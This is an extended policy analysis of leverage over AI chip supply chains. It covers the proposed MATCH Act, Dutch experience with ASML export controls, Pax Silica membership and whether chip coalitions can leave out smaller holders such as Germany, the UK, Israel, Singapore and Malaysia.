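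How easily a company can escape a territorial control by moving work abroad depends on what it makes. Zeiss would need years to move mirror production out of Oberkochen, because it would have to rebuild a 150-ton measuring instrument and persuade its specialists to emigrate. Arm already has many engineers in the United States, who could presumably take over the next core if Britain blocked work in Cambridge. German law therefore gives much firmer control over mirrors than British law gives over processor designs. A packaging contractor with plants in four countries could shift some orders within months.

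Export controls exist to keep goods away from dangerous users. If Germany stopped mirror shipments to the Netherlands to win a trade dispute with Washington, it would have trouble convincing a European court that public security required the ban.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would extend American law further into allied supply chains. Its main targets are ASML and Tokyo Electron, which still service advanced machines in Chinese factories where their American competitors may not. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls servicing the critical part of the bill because the factories depend on constant maintenance and spare parts.

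The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives the Commerce and State Departments 150 days from enactment to persuade each allied supplier country to match American controls. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking concrete steps. If diplomacy fails, Commerce must apply American controls to the country's equipment and to its servicing work in the Chinese factories the bill covers. Commerce may lift these controls when the country adopts equivalent rules.

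The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered in April, gives allies more time. It allows 240 days, with an extension of up to 60. It also expires after five years, so ChinaTalk goes too far in calling the resulting controls almost immutable. If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Senate's text would give allies until 31 May, or 29 August with the extension. The House committee's text would give them until 29 August, or 28 October with the extension.

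The treatment of components matters most for the smaller holders. An "allied supplier country" is any country outside the hostile group that makes covered equipment, and the definition of equipment includes components. Germany, Britain, Israel, Singapore, Austria and Switzerland could all qualify, and so could Malaysia if officials decided that the valves from VAT's factories there were hard enough to replace. Under the House committee's version, officials must consider optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks (wafer clamps), among other parts, and German plants make all three.

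Washington can also control a foreign machine through its components, without claiming the whole machine as American. Both texts allow Commerce to restrict the end use of an essential part. For example, Commerce could bar Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, from supplying light sources for machines that go to China. ASML would then have to choose between selling a machine to China and using Cymer's light source in it.

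In this case the component supplier's government controls the firm that buys the component. Germany might like to use Zeiss's mirrors in the same way, but it would have to attach conditions to trade inside the EU, and it has no law that would still apply to the mirrors after they leave the Netherlands.

By 5 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. In June its House sponsor had offered the version with a 240-day deadline as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), an article for CEPA, reports that the Act looked unlikely to succeed until new revelations about chip smuggling through Singapore strengthened the hawks in Congress. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip export bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval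 needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it. The final deadline could be 240 days, as in the June amendment, or 150, as in news reports from late November and December.

ASML makes about a fifth of its sales in China. JPMorgan estimates that the controls proposed in the MATCH Act would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country would not let others dictate its policies. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that his priority was to get the Act removed from the defence bill and that he was seeking European support.

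The Dutch have reportedly responded with lobbying, speeches and appeals to Brussels. Their government has apparently not threatened to withhold any EUV machines, even though the Netherlands has a monopoly on them and American AI companies need more every year.

### Did ASML give the Dutch leverage?

The last round of talks about ASML, held from 2022 to 2024 over DUV immersion machines for China, helps explain this restraint. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments about the talks and coded their answers. The post previews a longer paper and doesn't give the number of interviews.

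Leverage here means changing or limiting a great power's decisions through the risk that the holder of a chokepoint will cut off supply. The study tests whether a chokepoint gives a middle-sized country leverage by looking at the Netherlands, which should have it because hardly any country holds a stronger chokepoint than ASML. If the Dutch had little leverage, countries with weaker inputs can probably expect less.

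The United States and the Netherlands took turns tightening their rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers. In January 2023 it reached an unpublished deal with the Netherlands, which in June issued controls on machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay error measures how far a machine misaligns a new pattern with the one below. In October 2023 the United States set a zero de minimis limit for machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres going to advanced Chinese factories, which gave it jurisdiction over any such machine with an American part. The Netherlands adopted the same range in September 2024, and the American rule then stopped applying to the Dutch.

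Some of this looks like Dutch leverage. American officials described their October 2022 controls, which hurt the American toolmaker Lam Research most, as a down payment to win over the allies. The Dutch also got time, because licences issued in September 2023 let ASML keep shipping its better machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

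Dylan argues that most of these apparent concessions were not concessions. Washington would not have restricted its own firms unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences. One former US official said the Netherlands acted because the United States was forcing it to.

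The United States could have used the FDPR from the beginning. Former officials said it waited mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred to persuade. Some also feared that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

This is good evidence that the unspoken Dutch option to withhold machines had little influence in Washington. It is weaker evidence about how an actual threat would work, because the Dutch never made one. The interviewees may also prefer to remember themselves as loyal to allies rather than afraid of them. I would still count the delay as a real U.S. concession, even if both sides had agreed to it in advance. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to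 a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan. The United States seems to have made the concession because it wanted a willing ally, not because it feared a hostile supplier.

That kind of influence depends on who is president. Several of Biden's former officials now say they should have pushed allies harder and sooner, and the MATCH Act would add that pressure by setting a deadline.

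### Three conditions for leverage

From the Dutch case, Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power must meet:

1. It controls something the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing this would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, either in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

Germany's mirrors meet the condition on replacement better than any other input considered here, and they may also meet the condition on cost. ASML paid Zeiss SMT's group €4.41 billion in 2025, about 0.1% of German GDP. Patel estimates that 65 EUV machines could make enough chips in a year for about 19 gigawatts of data centres, which would cost more than $900 billion to build. The United States would lose less than that if the mirrors were withheld, because not all the machines would make AI chips, investors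 would spend some of the money on something else, and Taiwan and South Korea would bear part of the losses. But even a tenth of $900 billion is about twenty times what Zeiss would lose.

Timing weakens this advantage. If Zeiss stopped deliveries, chipmakers would hardly notice in the first months, while the United States could retaliate within days. It could cut off design software, as it did to China in 2025, stop Cymer's light sources, or raise tariffs on German cars. ChinaTalk lists threats to leave NATO and the withdrawal of access to Fable, Anthropic's AI model, among recent grievances of American allies. A German government would have to endure such pressure for a year or more before the Zeiss cutoff began to hurt.

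The other holders are further from meeting the conditions:

| Holder | Could the United States replace the input? | Who would lose more at first? | Main exposure to escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (mirrors) | Not for five to ten years | Germany | Car exports, defence |
| UK (Arm) | Yes, with x86 | The UK | Defence and intelligence ties, Arm's American business |
| Israel (design teams) | Partly, over about five years | Israel, whose engineers would lose their jobs | American weapons and military aid |
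| Malaysia and Singapore (packaging) | Mostly, in one to four years | Unclear | Exports to the United States, foreign-owned factories |

Israel's position is especially weak because the firms that need its engineers also employ them. If the Israeli government ordered NVIDIA's teams to stop work, NVIDIA would have a strong reason to hire in other countries and not return.

Malaysia and Singapore would lose very little by putting less effort into catching smugglers while keeping their packaging plants open. Washington could not easily prove that this was deliberate, and it has no customs officers of its own to send. In practice, though, Washington has mostly been the one putting pressure on them, as with Malaysia's permit rule.

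### Pooling the inputs

Middle powers might have more leverage if they acted together. If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea agreed to withhold lithography machines, optics, chemicals and memory at the same time, the United States could not quickly replace any of these goods. Retaliation would also have to cover four economies, which would hurt American companies more than retaliating against one.

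Pooling helps most when one member holds the substitutes for another's input. Nikon and Canon are the firms most likely to learn to make EUV mirrors, so a pool with both Germany and Japan would close off the best alternative to Zeiss. Malaysia and Singapore would need the Philippines, Vietnam and Thailand to join, because packaging work would otherwise move there. The UK would gain less, because the main substitute for Arm is American and no pool of middle powers could withhold it.

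Washington could, however, split the group by offering each member a separate deal. A simple game shows why that might work. Suppose each member gains 6 units if they all hold out and the United States gives way. A member that settles early while the others hold out gains 8, because Washington rewards it. A member that holds out alone while the others settle loses 5. If they all settle, none of them gains or loses.

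| | The others hold out | The others settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 6 | −5 |
| Settle | 8 | 0 |

Settling is better for each member whatever the others do, so everyone settles and gets 0, though all of them would prefer 6. To change this, the pool would have to pay members more than 2 for holding out, and more than 5 to anyone left holding out alone. But members that have already settled have little reason to pay, so the members would need to set the money aside in advance or bind themselves by law to pay it.

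American practice is already close to the game. The December 2024 rule exempts some countries and offers South Korea an exemption if it copies American controls. Under the MATCH Act, Commerce could lift its controls on each country as that country matched them. If Japan matched the American rules in month three, the Netherlands would face the deadline with one fewer partner, and ASML would still be at risk from the American controls while Tokyo Electron would not.

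The EU can bind its members through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it restrict exports to a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy. The decision needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. To block it, Washington would have to win over at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the population. That would be possible, and the procedure takes months, but it is a much better defence than a promise. It would cover Dutch machines and German optics, but not British, Israeli or Asian inputs.

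Past cases give some support to each side. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments ordered their companies to carry on, and Reagan gave up a few months later, as ChinaTalk recounts. One of the companies was John Brown, a Scottish firm that built turbines under an American licence. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade its companies to comply, but many left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there rather than risk losing American banks and investors.

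In 2018 the United States did not need to split the governments, because it could pressure the companies directly. ASML depends on American light sources, software and customers, so its position looks more like Total's than John Brown's. A pool of governments would therefore have to protect its companies from American penalties, perhaps by covering their losses, before it could rely on them to hold out.

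ChinaTalk argues that the allies will tolerate the MATCH Act because it threatens particular companies rather than the allies' national security. Reiners expects coercion to backfire and strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe. They could both be right, since a government can give in this year and start reducing its dependence to prepare for the next dispute.

### Does American reach make membership unnecessary?

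If nearly every machine contains a chip that counts as American, the United States can put the whole supply chain under its own law. A denial coalition would then not need the consent of Germany, the UK or Israel, because Washington could write the rule and foreign companies would obey it for fear of losing American technology. This is the strongest form of indirect coverage, and the Dutch case suggests that the holders could do little to resist it.

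One weakness is enforcement. A rule stops large, visible companies such as ASML and Zeiss, which have American assets to lose, but it does much less to stop a small trading firm in Kuala Lumpur or an engineer who changes employers. ChinaTalk notes that most of the field engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese and would stay there if their employers left. Unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts. To find out who supplies these vendors, American officials would need police, customs and company records from other countries, and governments that feel bullied are slower to share them.

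The United States may also choose not to use its reach. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has not substantially updated its chip controls since December 2024. Even if the MATCH Act passes, Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply it. If an American president relaxed the rules to get a deal with Beijing, a coalition that relied entirely on them would lose its controls, while German or British controls would stay in force.

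A slower danger is that toolmakers will design out American parts. Under a 25 percent limit, a toolmaker whose machines contain 30 percent controlled American content can escape the rule by replacing about a sixth of that content. Under a zero limit, partial replacement achieves nothing, so toolmakers have no reason to make small changes and more reason to remove American content entirely. That is nearly impossible today, because they would also need chips made without any American machines. China is trying hardest to produce such chips. If it succeeds, a European or Asian toolmaker that wants to escape American law may have to buy Chinese chips, which the rule was not meant to encourage.

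The foreign reach of American export controls is least useful to coalitions that the United States doesn't lead or that have a purpose other than denying supply. The United States can use the FDPR to block shipments but not to compel them, so a supply club would still want Germany as a member. The rule also can't be used to get inspectors into foreign factories for a limits agreement, and the agreement's other members would probably not accept American export law as a check on American AI companies.

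A coalition of middle powers without the United States would have only its members' own laws, which mostly apply only within their borders. So it would need Germany to control German optics and Britain to control Arm's British designs. It would also have to plan for how to respond if Washington used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against it, which it might.

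## How coalitions have treated these states since 2022

The United States has tried several ways of grouping countries around chips since 2022, and the place of the five smaller holders has varied. None of the five belonged to the first two groups. In January 2025 an American export rule put Germany and the UK in its top tier and Israel, Singapore and Malaysia in the tier below. By the end of that year Israel and Singapore, but not Germany, were founding members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply group.

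| State | Chip 4, 2022–23 | US–Dutch–Japanese arrangement, 2023 | Diffusion tier, January 2025 | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | No | 1 | Joined June 2026 | Expected to sign |
| United Kingdom | No | No | 1 | Founder | Signed |
| Israel | No | No | 2 | Founder | Signed |
| Singapore | No | No | 2 | Founder | Signed |
| Malaysia | No | No | 2 | Outside | No |
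| Netherlands | No | Yes | 1 | Joined June 2026 | Expected to sign |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | 1 | Founder | Signed |
| South Korea | Yes | No | 1 | Founder | Signed |
| Taiwan | Yes | No | 1 | Guest | No |

### Two small groups of producers

In March 2022 the Biden administration proposed a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the press called Chip 4. The proposal involved little more than regular meetings on how to keep supplies moving in a crisis, with possible cooperation on subsidies and research later. Even this was awkward for South Korea, because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 percent of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix both had large memory factories in China. Seoul agreed to a preliminary meeting that September but kept insisting that the group was not directed against anyone. Senior officials from the four first met in February 2023, by video, and discussed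 an early-warning system for shortages. The group has done little in public since.

Chip 4 left out the Netherlands and all five smaller holders. That was an odd choice for an early-warning system, since closures in Malaysia had stopped car plants the year before. But more members would probably not have saved the group, which seems to have stalled mainly because South Korea, a member, worried about China's reaction.

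The 2023 arrangement involved fewer states but required much more of them. In January, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools, much as the United States had done three months earlier. The three governments published no text and set up no organisation, and each wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect on 23 July and cover 23 types of equipment. They don't mention China, but exporters need a separate licence for each sale there, while sales to 42 friendly destinations get simpler treatment. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September.

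Chip inputs did decide who was in this group, because its members were home to nearly all the firms that made the restricted machines. Germany was left out even though Zeiss and Trumpf make essential parts of ASML's machines. The negotiators apparently accepted the nested-supplier argument, at least at first. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that Washington was trying to bring in Germany and South Korea. Neither formally joined, but Germany added some chip technologies to its national export control list that July. The arrangement consisted of parallel national rules, so a state could contribute by copying them.

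### The Diffusion tiers

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before it left office in January 2025. The framework was an American rule, not signed by any other government, on how many advanced AI chips each country could import. But to write it, officials had to decide which countries they trusted.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Germany and the UK. Companies there could import chips almost freely. Tier 3, which included China and Russia, could expect to get none. All other countries, including Israel, Singapore and Malaysia, were in Tier 2. Austria and Switzerland were also in Tier 2, even though they make mask writers and vacuum valves, while New Zealand was in Tier 1.

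The rule capped each Tier 2 country's imports at 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. The cap therefore allowed:

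**790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips**

With chips of the next generation, which are about 2.3 times as fast, it allowed only about 22,000.

A Tier 2 government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Large cloud companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries could also get a general approval outside the caps if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Under that approval, a company with a million identical accelerators could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Israeli and Singaporean cloud companies could not apply because their headquarters were in Tier 2 countries.

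Israel's ranking looks harsh, given that NVIDIA designs most of its network chips there. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended better treatment for major partners such as Israel, India and Poland. However, the rule was meant to control where chips went, so a country's help in making them mattered little. By that standard, concern about Singapore and Malaysia was reasonable.

The tiers were never really tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. One of its complaints was that demoting dozens of countries to second-tier status would have damaged relations with them.

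### Who joined Pax Silica, and when

Pax Silica began in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Israel and Singapore had gone from Tier 2 to founding members in eleven months, although their roles in chipmaking had changed little. By then the United States had a new president and was looking for supply partners rather than deciding who could safely import chips.

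Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended the Pax Silica launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Taiwan later endorsed the declaration without signing it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has a lesser status in Pax Silica than Greece or El Salvador, probably because few governments recognise it as a state.

The Netherlands also attended without signing. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the founders, but the Dutch trade minister did not sign until 23 June 2026. The government said it wanted to move together with its European partners, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). The European Commission signed for the whole EU that week, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Germany joined at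 the same summit.

EU membership did not prevent Germany from joining sooner. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists Sweden and Finland as members, but Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* does not include them among the ten that joined at the June summit, so they must have signed earlier. Germany evidently saw no great harm in waiting six months, and the United States went ahead without it.

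The summit brought the total to 24 signatories, and by August there were 25. Malaysia had still not joined in July, when Simanjuntak (2026), writing for the Asia Society, found that Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members.

### What members promised and what they got

The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a very general statement that its signatories share a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and need a reliable supply chain. Reuters, in a report republished by The Jerusalem Post, calls the framework non-binding. Members gain access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington hopes to lead them towards joint projects and export controls.

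There is little sign of the money yet. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system in Panama, worth up to $50 million, that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to flag suspicious ones. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract by mid-November. The system might later expand to other countries. It would probably do more against chip smuggling in Port Klang than in Panama, but Malaysia would have to agree.

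Membership in Pax Silica did not guarantee access to American AI either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of Pax Silica countries, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington has since reversed the decision, but Simanjuntak reports that India, which had joined in February, asked for reassurance that its access would not be cut off again.

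A separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. It commits them to "pro-growth" regulation of AI, as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Weighs Banning Nations From Pax Silica*. When the first countries signed it in June, Helberg said "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Signing on those terms does not show whether a state would accept a limits agreement.

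### Malaysia's separate agreement

Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025, seven weeks before the Pax Silica launch. The US kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent but removed it for some, and Malaysia opened its market further to American products.

The security clauses matter more here. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls and to align with those the United States imposes unilaterally. It must also keep its companies from "backfilling", or selling a restricted buyer the goods that American firms may no longer sell. If the United States restricts trade with a third country on national security grounds and Malaysia shares the concern, Malaysia must take a measure of similar effect. Malaysia also promised not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States.

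On paper, Malaysia accepted firmer duties outside Pax Silica than Singapore or Israel did by joining it. The export control clauses serve a denial coalition, and the promise on minerals serves a supply club. But the promise does not cover chip packaging, so it would not stop Malaysia from closing its plants in an emergency, as it did in 2021.

It is unclear how firmly the agreement now binds Malaysia. It takes effect only after both sides complete their legal procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of the pressure that had led Malaysia to sign. Malaysia also has some room to decide which American concerns it shares.

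Cambodia and Indonesia made the same choice as Malaysia, signing similar agreements in October 2025 and February 2026. Simanjuntak argues that most Southeast Asian governments prefer such deals to Pax Silica because they bring investment and market access without a visible alignment with Washington. The Philippines got a 4,000-acre industrial zone, which a trade deal would not normally include, but the zone has drawn large protests over water, electricity and the possible displacement of Indigenous people.

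### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had all joined by February. They signed it at a "Founders Retreat", so the list probably reflects when states joined more than what they make.

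Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories want to protect sensitive technology, including components, materials and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. They also want to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to cover Arm's fastest cores and the knowledge of a retired NVIDIA engineer, and Singapore's port clearly counts as infrastructure.

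The members plan five working groups:

| Working group | Where a smaller holder could contribute most |
|---|---|
| Policies that favour innovation | No obvious candidate |
| Use of advanced AI across the economy | No obvious candidate |
| Supply chain cooperation | Germany on optics, the UK on processor designs |
| Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs | Singapore on shipping |
| Security and resilience of advanced AI | Israel and the UK on the movement of expertise |

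The right-hand column is a guess based on what each state holds, because the governments have not announced who will lead the groups. Two of the groups would benefit from the help of a state that has not signed. Germany knows more than any signatory about who makes the parts for Zeiss's mirrors, and a group on shipping hubs cannot see Malaysian customs records unless Malaysia shares them.

The declaration's reported terms do not immediately restrict any trade. They call for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies, which leaves decisions with national governments. The signatories also agreed to work together against economic coercion, but the published accounts mention no penalty for a member that does nothing.

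The Financial Times, as cited by Open Magazine, reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a similar Bloomberg report about the three countries. By 5 December, no news outlet appeared to have reported that any of them had signed. A delay of two or three weeks may mean nothing, but the Dutch had a reason to hesitate because Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act.

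After joining the Pax Silica supply coalition, the Netherlands still resisted the denial coalition that Washington wanted, and its opposition to the MATCH Act had not softened. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reported in late November that the government thought the bill went too far. Days later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" beside the French president in Paris (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

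### China's response

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched China's own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 nations formally established, according to PYMNTS. Kazakhstan, an important potential source of critical minerals, joined both this organisation and Pax Silica.

The US government disapproved of this. Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported for Reuters on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to warn the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. The letter did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was that countries could not have it both ways. Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter, or whether it would change the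 text first.

Kazakhstan was then the only country known to be in both groups, so the letter would not have required Germany, the UK, Israel or Singapore to leave either group. It could still have made it harder for Malaysia to join Pax Silica later if it wanted to keep the option of working with China's organisation.

China's embassy in Washington responded to the report by saying it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such moves would only stifle progress in AI. After the San Francisco Declaration, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". It argued that excluding China would raise costs and lose the signatories' companies a market, but it did not threaten any signatory with retaliation.

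Beijing took Malaysia's trade agreement more seriously. In November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysian officials it had "grave concerns" about parts of the text. China presumably cares more about a duty to follow American export controls than about a general declaration, whoever signs it.

### How far membership followed chip inputs

At the Hudson Institute in early 2026, Helberg said he was looking for "capable partners" and was in talks with countries that had "unique capabilities". Chip inputs explain only part of the resulting list. Of the 24 signatories in June, four belong to the leading six and four are second-tier holders. The other sixteen include countries that can offer a supply club minerals (Chile, Kazakhstan), energy and investment (Qatar, the UAE), or a canal (Panama). The list also includes Costa Rica and the Philippines, which package chips, but Malaysia, which packages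 more, is not on it.

Politics and timing explain much of the gap. Taiwan's status kept it from signing, the Netherlands waited for the rest of Europe, and Malaysia preferred a bilateral deal. Singapore joined even though 66 percent of Singaporean respondents in a 2026 survey by the local research institute ISEAS would choose China over the United States if they had to, up from 47 percent a year earlier. The survey may not reflect the government's views. Simanjuntak plausibly argues that the government saw signing as a way to balance its close trade with China against its security ties with the United States without giving up much.

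Membership of Pax Silica is a poor guide to which of the five states would join a coalition with binding obligations. Singapore joined, but it might well decide differently if it had to stop sales to China or open its warehouses to foreign inspectors, and so might other members. Malaysia agreed to export control obligations when the United States offered a trade deal and threatened tariffs, even though it stayed out of Pax Silica.

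States have grouped themselves differently again on AI safety. On 9 November 2026, six days before the meeting in San Francisco, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. They promised better reporting of serious incidents and a common framework for evaluating advanced models. The companies also promised to have ways to shut their models down. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the UK.

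Of the five smaller holders, only the UK signed the Paris text. The United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan also did not sign. The text does not cap AI development or give anyone the right to inspect a chip factory, so these absences matter little for now. But if the Paris group ever grew into an agreement to limit AI development, it would at first include the home countries of ASML and Arm, while Zeiss's mirrors and the factories that make most advanced chips would be outside it.

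### Did an absence cause a failure?

There is little evidence that leaving out a smaller holder has damaged any of these groups. The clearest failure of the 2023 arrangement was among its own members. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of chipmaking tools in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers, all of which are American, Japanese or Dutch. That was 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee blamed much of this on differences between the three countries' rules, which let Japanese and Dutch firms make some sales that were illegal for their American competitors.

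Germany's absence probably did much less harm, at least in lithography. The Chinese team with the EUV prototype still lacks good mirrors, so Germany's absence evidently did not let it obtain Zeiss's optics. German lasers, power supplies and mask equipment may have reached Chinese toolmakers in ways that Germany would have restricted as a member, but no public figures show how much this helped them.

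South Korea, one of the leading six, is a better example of an absence that did harm. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of that year. The United States stopped most of this trade in December 2024 by extending its own controls to foreign-made memory. But it's unclear that membership in the 2023 arrangement would have helped, because the arrangement covered tools and not memory.

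Among the smaller holders, smuggling through Singapore and Malaysia is the strongest candidate for a harm caused by leaving states out. Neither country belonged to any of these groups in 2024, when smugglers were bringing AI chips into China by various routes. Customs cooperation might have stopped some of the shipments. Singapore later joined Pax Silica, but this does not clearly show whether membership reduces smuggling, because Pax Silica has not required anything of Singapore's customs service.

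Pax Silica has had little opportunity to fail because a member was missing. Suppose that in any one year there is a 5 percent chance of a stoppage at a German supplier that Pax Silica could help with. The chance of no such stoppage in the six months before Germany joined was then √0.95, or about 97 percent. Nothing went wrong in those months, but that was likely whether or not Germany was a member.

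The one big supply shock of the club's first year hit countries that were already members. The Iran war stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling and other steps. It had joined the club in January, but membership gave it no way to ship through the strait. A shared stock of helium would have helped, but the members had not agreed to build one.

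## Whether a coalition can leave them out

The case for leaving out the smaller holders has four premises:

1. The leading six control the decisive steps in making AI chips.
2. The smaller holders' inputs reach chipmakers through those steps.
3. Members can therefore control these inputs through their own firms and laws (indirect coverage).
4. Each added member makes agreement harder.

The argument works fairly well for a coalition that only wants to keep EUV machines out of China, but badly for one that has to know where every accelerator is.

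### How well the premises hold

The leading six control most of the decisive steps. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one. He places all of those firms in five countries. Zeiss's mirrors are the clearest exception to the six's control. Which steps are decisive also depends on the goal. TSMC and ASML can decide who gets a new accelerator, but they have no special ability to find one that went missing after the sale.

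The premise about how inputs reach chipmakers fits Zeiss's EUV mirrors, which all go through ASML, but it doesn't fit Arm, which can send a design straight to a Chinese company that can have the chip made at SMIC. German mask tools and power supplies can also go directly to China. The premise is technically true in these cases because China is one of the leading six, but that doesn't help a denial coalition whose target is China. It would hold much better if China joined a limits agreement, because the Chinese government would then have to account for what arrived there. The premise doesn't apply to the ports of Malaysia and Singapore, because accelerators reach them after the decisive steps.

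Indirect coverage works when members want to stop something, as the Dutch do with exports of EUV machines to China. But no member's law can make Zeiss deliver if Berlin forbids it, or get an inspector into a warehouse at Port Klang. A denial coalition can tolerate these gaps to some extent. Indirect coverage is much less useful to a supply club, which needs deliveries, or to a limits agreement, which needs access and records.

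Simple arithmetic supports the premise that more members make agreement harder. If every member has a veto and each independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, all six members of a coalition would accept it 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), and all eleven members of a larger one 31 percent of the time (0.9¹¹). The real difference would be smaller, because allies tend to vote together. *The Closing Window* predicts that coordination will become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, but suggests that the United States and China could each bring in their allies.

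A coalition can also add members without adding vetoes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, any number of states can join, but only the United States and China initially sit on the Executive Council. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees. With two vetoes, the rule in the example passes 81 percent of the time, whether the agreement has six members or sixty. The difficulty is then getting states to join on these terms. Germany would have to accept limits on its industry that the United States and China could tighten without its vote.

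### Four ways to defeat a coalition from outside

A country left out of the coalition could withhold supplies from its members, supply a rival chip industry, let controlled goods be diverted, or deny inspectors access to sites and records.

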